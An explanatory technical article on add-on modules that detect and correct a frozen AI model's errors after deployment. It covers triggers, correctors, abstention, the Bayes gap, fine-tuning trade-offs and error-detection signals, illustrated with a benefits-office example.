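# Added modules that correct an AI system's decisions after deployment

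## The parts of a system that corrects its own decisions

Every deployed AI model makes some mistakes, and the organisation running it often cannot change the model each time it finds one. A common remedy is to add a second component that monitors the model's outputs and revises, replaces or withholds some of them. Engineers have built such components for image classifiers, language models and robots. The deployed model is called the primary model, and it is called frozen if nobody changes its weights (the numbers learned in training) after deployment.

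Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 applications a day. The primary model reads each one, decides whether to pay, refuse or ask for more documents, sets a monthly amount, and writes a letter giving the reasons. If it gets 9,500 applications right, the other 500 applicants either wait for money they are owed or receive money the office will later want back.

### Why the correction comes from outside

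Gorban, Grechuk and colleagues (2021) explain in *High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning* why operators of large systems can rarely retrain the model on its mistakes. They need all the training data to preserve the model's existing skills, and correcting each error takes a large computation. Retraining may also introduce new errors, and nobody knows in advance how likely this is.

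*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares old and new versions of several open language models on the same questions. Qwen3 scored 3.1 percentage points higher than its predecessor, Qwen2.5, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but failed 31 of the 1,196 problems that Qwen2.5 had solved. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, it scored 2.1 points higher but failed 365 of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. Even at the lower of these two failure rates, an update to the benefits model would give wrong decisions to about 250 applicants a day whom the old version had treated correctly.

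These are whole new releases, though, and a small repair to one model may do less harm. Multiple-choice exams also count lucky guesses as knowledge. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared almost 30 models with their own earlier checkpoints and subtracted the losses that guessing alone would produce. They found mostly low to moderate forgetting, less than the earlier literature had reported. Retraining need not badly damage a model, but the office can't tell from an average score which applicants lose out.

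Regulation adds a second reason, though a weaker one than it first appears. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) notes that a "substantial modification" can change how the EU AI Act classifies a high-risk system, and that the US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers specify planned model changes in advance. Whether a change needs fresh approval depends on the system's purpose and risk. The survey also warns that output filters and post-processing rules may count as relevant changes, so adding a module does not exempt the office from change control.

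Sometimes the office has no access to the model's weights, for example because it rents the model from a company that only answers queries. *Risk-Controlled Correction for Frozen Multimodal Models under Missing Modalities* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents GUARD, a method designed for this case. GUARD needs the model's predictions and its internal representations of the input, but not its weights.

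### One application and five parts

One of the 10,000 applications is from a cleaner who earns 1,240 a month. The primary model treats the figure as weekly pay, which puts her over the income limit, so it outputs a refusal.

Before the letter goes out, the trigger computes a score. A trigger consists of a signal and a rule for acting on it. Here the signal combines the model's low probability for its own answer with a mismatch between the form and the attached payslip, and the rule is to act when the score passes 0.70. The cleaner's application scores 0.81, so the corrector, the component that produces a changed output, recalculates her income from the payslip and proposes a payment of 212 a month.

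That proposal replaces the refusal only if the office's rule for which output stands allows it. The rule lets the corrector change a refusal to a payment by itself but sends any change from payment to refusal to a caseworker, so the payment goes out. The fifth part, the decision record, stores the original refusal, the score of 0.81, the correction and the versions of every component in use. If the score had been 0.60, the refusal would have stood and the cleaner would have had to appeal.

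Published designs divide the work in other ways. In *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants*, Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues (2018) use "corrector" for the combination of a classifier that separates risky situations from normal ones and a new decision rule for the risky ones. Their term covers both the trigger and the corrector of the benefits office. GUARD reverses the order by first constructing a candidate correction from a mix of the frozen model's probabilities and an estimate drawn from similar labelled cases. A small scoring model then rates the candidate, and the frozen output stands unless the rating passes the threshold. Pham Cong and colleagues separate the two steps because a correction that helps on average can still harm individual cases.

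A false trigger fires on an output that was right. A harmful correction makes the outcome worse than the primary model's own output would have been. Either failure can occur without the other. If the trigger fires on a justified refusal and the corrector arrives at the same refusal, the office has wasted some computation but the applicant has lost nothing. The trigger may also fire on a real error, such as a payment that is slightly too low, and the corrector may replace the payment with a refusal.

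### Override, revision and abstention

An override replaces the primary model's output with another decision, as in the cleaner's case. In robotics, *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) adds a tiny network to a frozen model that turns images and instructions into movements. When the trigger fires, the network reads the robot's 14 joint angles, and its commands fully replace the frozen model's for 40 steps, within a limit on how far each joint may move. Control then returns to the frozen model. The paper compares this network with a scripted retreat to the robot's position 120 steps earlier. Such a retreat is a fallback, a simpler controller or less capable model that takes over when the trigger fires.

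A revision changes part of the output and keeps the rest. If the benefits model correctly approves a payment but gets the amount wrong, the corrector can change the amount and the sentence in the letter that mentions it. Revisions can be hard to distinguish from overrides when the output is a set of probabilities. GUARD's mixture, for example, keeps some weight on the frozen model's prediction. It may leave the most probable class the same and change only the confidence, but if it makes another class the most probable, it in effect overrides the decision for anyone who acts on the answer.

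Abstention withholds the output, with or without passing the case to a person. Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues (2024), in *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees*, attach to a classifier a module that either approves its label or returns a special mark of rejection. They ask for two separate guarantees:

- a minimum probability that the module accepts a label, given that the label is right;
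- a minimum probability that it rejects a label, given that the label is wrong.

A module's overall accuracy doesn't show how well it catches errors. If 9,500 of 10,000 decisions were right, a module that approved every decision would be right 95% of the time but catch none of the 500 errors.

Abstention can't replace a correct answer with a wrong one, but it can withhold a correct answer. The ReFrain method in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) can only keep the model's answer or abstain, so it calibrates its veto threshold on held-out images by the loss of originally correct answers. Abstention also creates work for staff. If the trigger in the benefits office withholds 300 applications a day and each takes a caseworker ten minutes, the office needs 50 hours of casework a day.

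### Where the module can sit

The earliest point where an added module can act is the input. In the benefits office, a module might sharpen a blurred payslip before the primary model reads it. Methods that reconstruct a missing sensor stream also repair the input, which the primary model then processes as usual.

A module can also change a network's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes on the way to its answer. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) does this for an object detector whose camera or laser sensor delivers corrupted data. Small repair modules adjust the detector's activations while the detector itself stays fixed. The modules' scaling factors start at zero, so before training the combined system gives exactly the same outputs as the original detector.

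At the output end, a module can adjust the scores from which a language model picks its next token (a word or piece of a word). Kishore (2026), in *Safe Error Correction for Language Models*, computes the adjusted scores as

ℓ̂ = ℓ_base + g · W_up(GELU(W_down h))

where ℓ_base holds the frozen model's scores and h is its last internal state. The two matrices W_down and W_up form a small trainable network with a standard non-linear function, GELU, between them, and g is a single learned number that scales the result. Since g is the same for every token, this design has no trigger: it adjusts all outputs, right or wrong. Right answers on a 60-question exam rose from 7 to 32. That is weak evidence, because all 60 questions appear word for word in the training data.

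In a variant of the experiment, Kishore moved the module's attachment point to the seventh of the model's 35 layers, so that its changes passed through 27 further layers. This version answered 30 exam questions. A second stage of training left that figure unchanged, but the score on a small sample of general-knowledge questions fell sharply to 13%, even though the primary model's weights had not changed. The exact number deserves little trust because it comes from one run and Kishore did not keep the trained module. Still, the mechanism is fairly clear. A module that changes a model's activations can ruin its output even when the model's own weights are frozen.

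The final position for a corrector is between a decision and its execution. The robot's corrector sits there, as would a check on the benefits office's payment file an hour before the bank receives it. A module in this position can stop an action without access to the model's internals. This matters for rented models because, as Sheng and Lu point out, models available only through a query interface do not expose their hidden states or output scores.

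### What "itself" refers to

In the phrase "a system that corrects its own decisions", "system" means the primary model together with the modules added to it. Gorban and colleagues describe a "system + corrector" complex in which the original model remains intact. The primary model usually learns nothing from the correction, so if the office switches the corrector off, the next cleaner with the same payslip gets the same refusal. A language model that drafts an answer and then revises it is a partial exception because the same weights serve as both primary model and corrector, but even then the weights don't change.

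Retraining differs from adding a module because it changes the primary model, often all of it. Weight-editing methods such as ROME and MEMIT change less of the model. They locate where a language model stores a particular fact and rewrite the weights there. The correction then applies whenever the model uses those weights, without a trigger that turns it on case by case.

Having people review every case leaves the model unchanged, as an added module does, but it doesn't select which cases need review. At ten minutes each, reviewing 10,000 applications a day would take 1,667 hours, or more than 200 full-time caseworkers. The purpose of a trigger is to select the few hundred that get a second look. People can still take part, for instance by deciding the cases on which the system abstains, but this raises the separate question of who is responsible for the result.

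### What an ideal corrector would do

The most-used list of requirements comes from Gorban, Tyukin and their co-authors. In their 2018 paper on linear discriminants, they ask that a corrector be simple, that it "not damage the skills of the legacy system" (the primary model) where that system works well, that it learn quickly without repeated rounds of training, and that it fix new mistakes without undoing earlier fixes.

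The wording of the requirements for correctors has changed over the years. *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems* (2016) called for fast learning, no effect on the original system's functionality, and components that the original system could reuse. *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018) required that a corrector "not change" existing skills, which is stricter than forbidding damage to them.

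Reversibility is not on the list of requirements for a corrector, though summaries sometimes add it. In 2021 Gorban and colleagues presented it as a consequence of keeping the corrector external, because one can always recover the original system.

A simple corrector leaves a system's correct decisions unharmed only while it fixes few errors. Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin (2020), in *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World*, report a test with a network that detects pedestrians. A corrector made of one artificial neuron, which separates errors from normal cases with a single linear function, removed more than ten false detections from street video without losing any true ones. As the number of fixes grew, the rate of true detections gradually fell. *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds* (2020) observes that errors and their correctors accumulate, so a long-running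 system will reach this limit.

Once the correctors begin to conflict, Gorban and colleagues accept that the operator has to retrain the model. Gorban, Grechuk and Tyukin had already proposed such a step, which they call interiorisation, in *Augmented Artificial Intelligence* (2018). A copy of the model without the correctors learns to reproduce the answers of the corrected model. The operator then has a model without added correctors, but can no longer remove the fixes one at a time because they are now in the weights.

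Fast learning pulls against any promise about new errors. The guarantee that Tyukin and colleagues derive depends on M, the number of labelled errors available for a given class, and on Δ, the share of those errors that the module should reject. The probability of rejecting a new error of that class is at least the largest value that (Δ − ε)(1 − 2e^(−2Mε²)) takes for any ε between 0 and Δ. With Δ at 0.9, that works out as follows:

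| Labelled errors (M) | Guaranteed chance of rejecting a new error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 46% |
| 100 | 73% |
| 1,000 | 84% |

These are worst-case lower bounds that assume nothing about the data, and a real module may do far better. Still, a benefits office that builds a corrector from the cleaner's case alone can guarantee almost nothing about how it will handle the next misread payslip.

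Removing a faulty corrector restores the primary model's behaviour from that moment on, but it does not undo the decisions already made. Someone still has to trace each letter and payment that went out in the meantime, and the office depends on its decision records to do this.

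## Working out which errors an added module can correct

Before the benefits office builds a corrector, it has to find out whether any added module could fix the errors it cares about. Some errors occur because the model handles its inputs badly, and others because the inputs lack the information needed to determine the answer. If two applicants file identical forms and only one qualifies, a module that reads only the forms will treat both alike and get one of them wrong.

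### The Bayes gap

Pham Cong and colleagues, who built GUARD, turn this limit into a theorem. Let X stand for everything the corrector can read about a case, including the primary model's output and internal representations. Among all cases with the same X, each possible answer is right with some frequency, and π(X) is the list of those frequencies. Statisticians call π(X) the Bayes prediction. The primary model outputs m(X), and the Bayes gap is the difference between the two:

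d(X) = m(X) − π(X)

According to the theorem, a correction computed from X can remove only the part of the expected loss that comes from the gap d(X). Where the gap is zero, no such correction lowers the expected loss, however often the model is wrong.

The proof requires a loss that is differentiable and convex in the model's raw scores z, has a finite average, and has a gradient of the form m(z) − t(y). Here t(y) is the right answer written as numbers, which for classification means 1 for the right class and 0 for every other. Log loss, which is −ln p when the model gives the right answer probability p, meets these conditions if the standard softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Squared error on a numerical prediction also meets them.

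The right answer affects the gradient only through t(y). The average of t(y) over all cases with the same X is π(X), so the gradient of the expected loss at a corrected output z′ is m(z′) − π(X). This gradient is zero only when the corrected prediction equals π(X), and that point is the minimum because the loss is convex. Moving the module deeper into the network doesn't remove this limit, because Pham Cong and colleagues also prove that any change to the activations computed from X has the same effect as some change to the output scores.

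Suppose 1,000 applications look identical to both the primary model and the corrector, and 700 of the applicants qualify. The office pays whenever the probability of qualifying is above 0.5.

| Probability of qualifying | Expected log loss | Decision | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (overconfident model) | 0.765 | pay all | 300 |
| 0.4 (model on the wrong side) | 0.795 | refuse all | 700 |
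| 0.7 (Bayes prediction) | 0.611 | pay all | 300 |

Correcting the probability from 0.9 to 0.7 closes the whole gap, but the office still pays everyone and 30% of the decisions are still wrong. The better probability helps only if something depends on it, such as a rule that sends every case below 0.8 to a caseworker. Pham Cong and colleagues use the same numbers to note that this correction raises the log loss by 0.25 whenever the more likely answer is right, which here is 700 cases in 1,000. The average loss still falls because the correction lowers the loss by 1.10 in each of the other 300 cases.

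Correcting a prediction of 0.4 to 0.7 flips the decision and cuts the error rate from 70% to 30%. The two faulty models have almost the same log loss, but correcting the one that predicts 0.4 prevents a net 400 wrong decisions, while correcting the one that predicts 0.9 prevents none. An office that mainly wants better decisions should therefore look for groups of cases where the model's preferred answer is not the one most often right.

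### Equal accuracy with unequal room for correction

A model's error rate doesn't show how much of its error a corrector can fix. Pham Cong and colleagues tested this on artificial data, where they knew π(X) because they had generated the answers from it. Each input consisted of ten random numbers. One setting controlled how ambiguous the right answer was given the input, and another how biased the primary model was. At each of 12 levels of ambiguity, the researchers adjusted the bias until the model was right about 65% of the time. All 12 models thus made about the same number of errors, but the mix of ambiguity and bias behind those errors differed.

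Over ten repetitions, the gain in accuracy correlated at 0.99 with the average squared gap. Correction added 0.11 to accuracy in the most biased configuration and nothing in the most ambiguous one. As the gap closed, the weight that GUARD's mixture gave to similar labelled cases fell from 0.75 to 0.03.

This is a good demonstration of the theorem but weak evidence about deployed systems. The theorem doesn't guarantee that accuracy will follow the squared gap, and the overconfident model in the table is a counterexample. On real data, as the paper acknowledges, nobody can vary the gap, the ambiguity and the error rate separately.

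### Estimating the gap on real cases

Nobody knows π(X) for a benefits application, but the office can estimate a lower limit on the gap. It collects labelled cases from normal operation, trains the strongest model it can on the inputs the corrector would read, and compares it with the deployed model on cases that neither has seen. If the new model has a lower loss, a corrector could in principle recover the difference, apart from sampling error. If the new model does no better, the inputs may not determine the answer, but the model may also be too weak or the labels too few.

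The result depends on what the corrector reads. Many cheap correctors read only the primary model's output probabilities. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, split the expected loss of such an output into three parts:

- miscalibration, for example when only 70% of the cases given a probability of 0.9 turn out positive;
- information that was in the input but that the output no longer carries;
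- uncertainty that remains even with the full input.

Recalibration, which maps each output probability to a new one, can reduce only the miscalibration. In the paper's example, half of the cases have a true frequency of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, but the model outputs 0.5 for all of them. That output is perfectly calibrated, but its average squared error is 0.25, of which 0.16 is lost information and 0.09 is remaining uncertainty. A corrector that reads only the 0.5 cannot improve the decisions, while one that reads the original input could cut wrong decisions from 50% to 10%. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) contains the general result that no post-processing of a calibrated model's output alone can lower its expected loss. *Beyond calibration* (2022) provides an estimator of a lower bound on the lost information.

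Labels are usually the expensive part, and Pham Cong and colleagues show how to do without some of them. Suppose the primary model's predictions are right on average when a payslip is attached. The office can then hide the payslips, group the applications that look alike without them, and average the model's full-information predictions within each group. These averages estimate π(X) for applicants who send no payslip. If the model is systematically wrong even with a payslip, the averages will be wrong too, and the office can't detect this from unlabelled data alone.

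Even when an error is reachable, a particular corrector may fail to fix it. Yang (2026), in *Less Loss, Fixed Weights*, studied 14 pairs of language models, each pairing a base model with a further-trained version that predicted ordinary web text less well. Since the base model had made better predictions from the same text, the increase in loss must lie within the Bayes gap. Yet a fixed bonus or penalty for each token recovered less than 10% of it. Adding a temperature, which sharpens or flattens all the probabilities together, raised the recovery to at most 36%. Even that may not mean the correction undid a systematic shift, because the same method recovered 29% in a simulation where Yang damaged a model at random. These corrections are the same in every context, so they can't target the contexts where the model goes wrong.

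### A module compared with fine-tuning

If the gap is large enough to be worth closing, the office can add a corrector or train the model further (fine-tuning). Kishore compares a module on a frozen language model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a widely used form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute. LoRA keeps each original weight matrix and trains two small matrices whose product the model adds to it. An operator can remove the addition later, but while it is in place it alters the model's internal processing of every input, whereas Kishore's module changes only the final scores.

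| Test | Frozen model alone | With the module | With LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam (60 questions) | 7 | 32 | 50 |
| Reworded exam (120) | not measured | 52 | 93 |
| MMLU, general knowledge (200) | 125 | 125 | 64 |
| BoolQ, reading comprehension (200) | 144 | 144 | 110 |
| Car-wash, practical reasoning (8) | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The model answered 83.3% of the exam questions correctly with LoRA and 53.3% with the module, but LoRA lowered its scores on the other three tests by between 17 and 75 percentage points. The 53.3% is the share of all exam questions answered correctly, although the paper describes it as the share of the model's errors that the module corrected. The frozen model got 53 questions wrong, and the module produced a net gain of 25.

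Kishore attaches serious caveats to the comparison. The reworded exam mostly adds phrases such as "Can you answer:" to the original questions, so neither version can test whether the corrections carry over to questions outside the training data. The 75-point loss amounts to six questions. The module had 34 million trainable parameters and LoRA had 6.6 million, though LoRA trained for more steps. Kishore also trained the module with a penalty for drifting from the frozen model's predictions, but describes no such penalty for LoRA. The caveats don't mention this difference, which may account for some of LoRA's losses.

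Other work supports the finding that LoRA learns more than a simple output correction. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) improved frozen models by learning a single adjustment to the token scores, but LoRA trained by reinforcement learning performed substantially better wherever the weights were available.

### How much existing skill fine-tuning costs

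Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) tested the trade-off more carefully in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. They taught a language model with 1.3 billion parameters 1,000 facts, one after another, and tried a range of settings for each training method. They then scored the model's answers to a separate set of questions, NaturalQuestions, using F1, which measures overlap with the reference answer. F1 fell by 89% after full fine-tuning and by 71% after LoRA.

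A third version of the model contained a memory layer, a table of a million slots of which each token uses only a few. Lin and colleagues updated only the slots that a new fact used heavily and ordinary text used rarely, and froze the rest of the model. This version learned as much as the others, and F1 fell by only 11%. The result supports confining changes to a small part of the system, but it doesn't test an add-on, because the model was trained with its memory layer from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to an existing model, which then goes through a recovery phase before it learns anything new.

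Losses can be smaller than this. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) used QLoRA, a memory-saving form of LoRA, to teach an 8-billion-parameter model to write programs in FORM, a language for symbolic algebra. The model's scores fell by 2.6 points on MMLU, 1.5 on school maths problems and 0.6 on a programming test.

The material taught probably explains much of the difference. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) froze different parts of a model in turn and found that forgetting depended on how much new factual content the model learned, whichever part the training changed. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) supports this. In its test on medical exam questions, LoRA learned and forgot about as much as full fine-tuning. LoRA gained 193 right answers and lost 286 old ones, while full fine-tuning gained 191 and lost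 264. Teaching the benefits model to tell monthly pay from weekly pay may be closer to the FORM case than to memorising facts, but the office would have to test that on its own model. *CapTrack* (2026) found that forgetting varies between model families and that larger models don't always forget less.

Milder forms of fine-tuning reduce forgetting, but sometimes the model also learns less. In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026), LoRA limited forgetting more consistently than five other parameter-efficient methods across twelve settings. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), full fine-tuning forgot more than LoRA but still finished with higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%. *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) limits forgetting by training only selected layers,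 or by training the new model to keep its outputs close to the old one's.

An added module can also score higher than LoRA. *Memory Decoder* (2025) attaches a trained memory to an unchanged language model to give it knowledge of a specialized field. On nine general language tasks, the combination averaged higher than either the base model or LoRA, while continued training of the whole model nearly halved the scores on two of them. These tasks mainly test whether the model keeps its general ability, so the results don't show which method learns the specialized field best.

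### Choosing between new inputs, retraining and a corrector

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado match a remedy to each part of the loss. Recalibration corrects miscalibration, a different score or internal representation recovers lost information, and only richer inputs or better data reduce the remaining uncertainty. For lost information, *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) reports older advice to "train a new model", but a corrector that reads the original input could also work.

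1. Draw about 4,000 recent decisions at random and have caseworkers establish the right answers, using whatever documents they need. At an error rate of 5%, the sample will contain about 200 errors. It should come from the conditions in which the corrector will run, because Pham Cong and colleagues found that a corrector fitted to one pattern of missing inputs could do harm under another.
2. Train a reference model on the files the corrector would read, and ask an experienced caseworker to decide a held-out share of the sample from the same files. If neither does better than the primary model, a corrector is unlikely to help. The office should look for a new input, such as payroll records from the tax authority, and repeat the test with it.
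3. If there is a gain, check how much of it recalibration alone achieves. Recalibration is the cheapest remedy, but if it only ever raises or lowers the model's confidence, it won't change which applicants get paid.
4. Build a corrector if the remaining errors fall into a few recognisable patterns, such as monthly pay read as weekly, or if the office has no access to the weights. Consider retraining if the errors are spread over many kinds of application, or if a trial corrector closes little of the gap that the reference model revealed.
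5. Before retraining, set aside cases that the current model decides correctly, and count how many of them the new version gets wrong. If there are too many, the office can keep the old model in service and use the retrained copy as a corrector, which confines any lost skills to the cases where the trigger fires.

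## Choosing the signal that triggers a correction

A trigger's signal is a number meant to be higher (or lower) when the output is wrong. Some signals need no extra computation, while others need as much as running a second model. Whether a signal helps also depends on how often the primary model is wrong.

### The break-even error rate

Suppose the primary model makes 10,000 decisions and gets 2% of them wrong. The trigger flags 80% of the errors and 5% of the correct decisions. The corrector fixes 90% of the errors it receives and turns 10% of the correct decisions it receives into errors. The table compares this case with one where the primary model gets only 0.2% wrong.

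| | 2% wrong | 0.2% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before correction | 200 | 20 |
| Errors caught | 160 | 16 |
| Errors fixed | 144 | 14.4 |
| False triggers | 490 | 499 |
| Right decisions spoiled | 49 | 49.9 |
| Errors after correction | 105 | 55.5 |

The same module nearly halves the errors of one model and nearly triples those of the other. The second model's error rate is a tenth of the first's, so the module fixes a tenth as many errors. But it turns about as many right decisions into wrong ones, because almost all of both models' decisions are right to begin with.

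Let e be the error rate, c the share of errors caught and r the share of caught errors fixed. Let f be the share of right decisions that set off a false trigger and s the share of those that the corrector spoils. The module fixes c·r·e of all decisions and spoils f·s·(1 − e). The two are equal at

e* = f·s / (c·r + f·s) = 0.005 / 0.725 ≈ 0.69%

The benefits model gets 5% of its decisions wrong, well above the break-even rate, and the module would cut its 500 daily errors to about 188. If the office later installs a much better primary model but keeps the old module, the module may add more errors than it removes. The new model's errors may also be harder to catch. If the trigger caught only 40% of them, the break-even rate would double to about 1.4%. The office therefore has to measure all four shares again after each update. It can lower the break-even rate by reducing false triggers or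 making them less harmful. If the corrector spoiled only 1% of the right decisions it received, the rate would fall to 0.07%.

### The model's own confidence

The cheapest signal is the probability that the model gives its own answer. For a classifier this is the maximum softmax probability, the largest of the class probabilities:

s(x) = max_c p(c | x)

A low confidence score s(x) triggers the correction. For generated text, a common equivalent is to trigger it when the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, −Σ p log p, averaged over the answer, is high. The model computes these probabilities anyway, though the provider of a rented model may not share them.

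Researchers usually score a signal by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) tested entropy on open language models of up to 8 billion parameters. Its AUROC averaged 0.78 on trivia questions without supporting text, but only 0.60 on the MMLU exam and 0.58 on school maths.

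If the model's probabilities aren't available, the office can ask it the same question K times instead of once and use the share of answers that match the most common one as the signal. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that members of a graduate course had collected from three OpenAI models, with K set to 50. Agreement weakly predicted correctness in every comparison.

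### Confident errors

A correction triggered by low confidence will miss errors that the model makes with high confidence. In Ding's data, gpt-4.1, a model from 2025, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the entries for GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. Of those high-agreement answers, 48% were wrong. The share was 28% for the smaller gpt-4.1-mini when it was told to reason step by step. Some of the agreement came from the position of the options, because reshuffling them often changed the model's preferred answer. A few questions may also have faulty answer keys. Newer models had the same problem in a small follow-up, and 36% of Claude Opus 4.7's high-agreement answers were wrong.

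A model can make a confident error because it never learned a fact, or despite having learned it. *HACK* (2025) places an error in the second group if the model has learned the right answer, gives a wrong one to a natural prompt, and has a certainty in the wrong answer above a set level. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found many such errors in Llama and Gemma models. The difference affects which corrector to use, because rephrasing the question may recover a fact the model has learned, while a missing fact has to come from another source.

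If the benefits model had assigned a 99% probability to the cleaner's pay being weekly, only the mismatch with the payslip could have triggered a correction, because the model's confidence score would not have signaled a problem.

### Distance from the training data

Most image classifiers compute a list of numbers, called features, just before their final scores. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the features h(x) of a new input lie from the nearest class in the training data:

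d(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average feature list of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features normally vary in each direction. The trigger fires when d(x) is large. The calculation takes little compute but requires access to the network's features and to training data.

Distance can flag a kind of input the model has never seen, such as a payslip in a new format. It misses errors on familiar inputs and flags unusual inputs that the model handles correctly. It also misses some unfamiliar inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to learn features that separate dogs from cats, so the distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. In larger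 networks, keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the useful directions differed from one kind of unfamiliar image to another, so an operator can't pick them in advance.

A system can combine confidence and distance by accepting an answer only if both scores pass. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the ImageNet collection mixed with images from outside it. The study counted every accepted outside image as an error and averaged the error rate over all levels of strictness. Adding Mahalanobis distance to confidence lowered this average from 9.8% to 7.7% when the outside images were very different from ImageNet, and from 24.1% to 22.6% when they were similar.

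These figures overstate the combination's benefit, because the measure uses whichever pair of thresholds works best on the test images. In another experiment, the researchers fixed the thresholds beforehand and used a different second score. F1, which balances wrongly accepted answers against wrongly rejected ones, rose only from 24.4 to 26.0.

### Disagreement between models

Gorbett and Jana use a second model to look for confident errors. It reads the question and the primary model's answer, and the signal is high when it finds the answer improbable:

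CMP = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log p_v(token t | question, earlier tokens))

Cross-model perplexity (CMP) is calculated from the probabilities that a second model assigns to the tokens in the primary model's answer, averaged over the answer's length. The second model makes one pass over the finished answer without generating any text. On MMLU, CMP had an average AUROC of 0.73, against 0.60 for the primary model's own entropy. On school maths, CMP was only slightly better than entropy, at 0.62 against 0.58. Having the second model write its own answer and comparing the two reached 0.90 on maths, but this requires generating a full extra answer for every case.

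This signal misses errors that both models make. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B on trivia questions, CMP scored 0.42, worse than chance, while Mistral's own entropy scored 0.85. Ding found shared errors in larger models too. On 15 GPQA questions that both gpt-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong, the two models chose the same wrong option 10 times, about twice as often as their general preferences among the options would predict.

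Still, disagreement between models catches some errors that confidence misses. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) examined the 5% of answers with the lowest uncertainty by the model's own measure and found that disagreement with other models was higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The second model does not always need to be stronger. Gorbett and Jana found no link on MMLU between CMP's success and the accuracy gap between the models, but a more accurate second model helped on trivia.

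### Explicit rules

A rule states a condition that every correct output must meet. For example, the benefits office might require the yearly income behind each decision to match the payslip. If the model reads the cleaner's 1,240 as weekly pay, the yearly income comes to 64,480, while the payslip implies 14,880, so the rule triggers a correction however confident the model was. Rules take almost no computation to run, but staff have to write them and update them when the law changes. Rules that express a legal or arithmetical necessity rarely cause false triggers, while rules of thumb, such as "income seldom doubles within a year", cause more.

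An output can satisfy every rule and still be wrong. *ARC-STAR* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from physics. Its primary model, Poseidon, forecasts the velocity of a fluid that cannot be compressed, so as much fluid must flow into any region as out of it. Leray projection, a standard method, forces a forecast to obey this rule. In eight of ten test settings, applying it changed the forecast's error by no more than 7%.

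### Ranking by risk within a budget

ARC-STAR instead ranks the regions of a forecast by risk and corrects as many as the computing budget allows. One corrector first adjusts the whole forecast. The system then divides the area into 64 square blocks and computes a risk score at every point p:

r(p) = |Δu| + |Δv| + 0.05 (|∂K/∂x| + |∂K/∂y|)

Δu and Δv are the changes in the two velocity components since the previous time step, and K = ½(u² + v²) is the kinetic energy per unit of mass. The score is high where the flow changes quickly or its energy varies sharply from point to point. The system can compute the score without knowing the true flow. It averages the score within each block, and a second corrector refines the k blocks with the highest averages. The result becomes the input for the next time step.

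Ranking the blocks is worthwhile because the errors cluster. After the first corrector ran, the worst 20% of blocks contained between 38% and 64% of the remaining error. The researchers compared their score with nine other ways of choosing blocks, using the same correctors and budgets. Their score gave the lowest or nearly the lowest error in all ten settings. In the setting where the second corrector had the least left to fix, the nine alternatives performed within 5% of one another.

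The paper's main result, at least a 36-fold reduction in error in every setting, comes from refining all the blocks, so it doesn't test the ranking. The first corrector alone removed 91% to 99% of the error, and each setting had only eight test runs.

The benefits office could use a budget in the same way by sending the 300 riskiest applications each day to caseworkers. That keeps the workload steady, but many of the 300 will need no correction on days when the system makes few errors, and some errors will fall outside the 300 when it makes many. With a fixed threshold, the office would instead send every application above a set level of risk, so the workload would vary from day to day.

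### Learned error predictors and probes

An office with enough labelled cases can train a classifier to predict whether an output is wrong. The classifier can combine other signals with details of the case, and may learn, for instance, that errors are common among applicants with two employers. Its main drawback is that it needs labels, although the office can reuse the decisions that caseworkers checked when it looked for correctable errors. The classifier can miss kinds of error absent from those labels. One of the nine alternatives to ARC-STAR's score was a network trained to predict the error. It performed best of all in one setting, but in another it barely improved on the first corrector alone.

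A probe is a small learned predictor that reads the primary model's internal activations. The usual form is

p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the hidden state at one layer and token, w and b are learned, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. A probe costs far less to run than a second model, but it needs access to the activations, and a new primary model generally needs a new probe.

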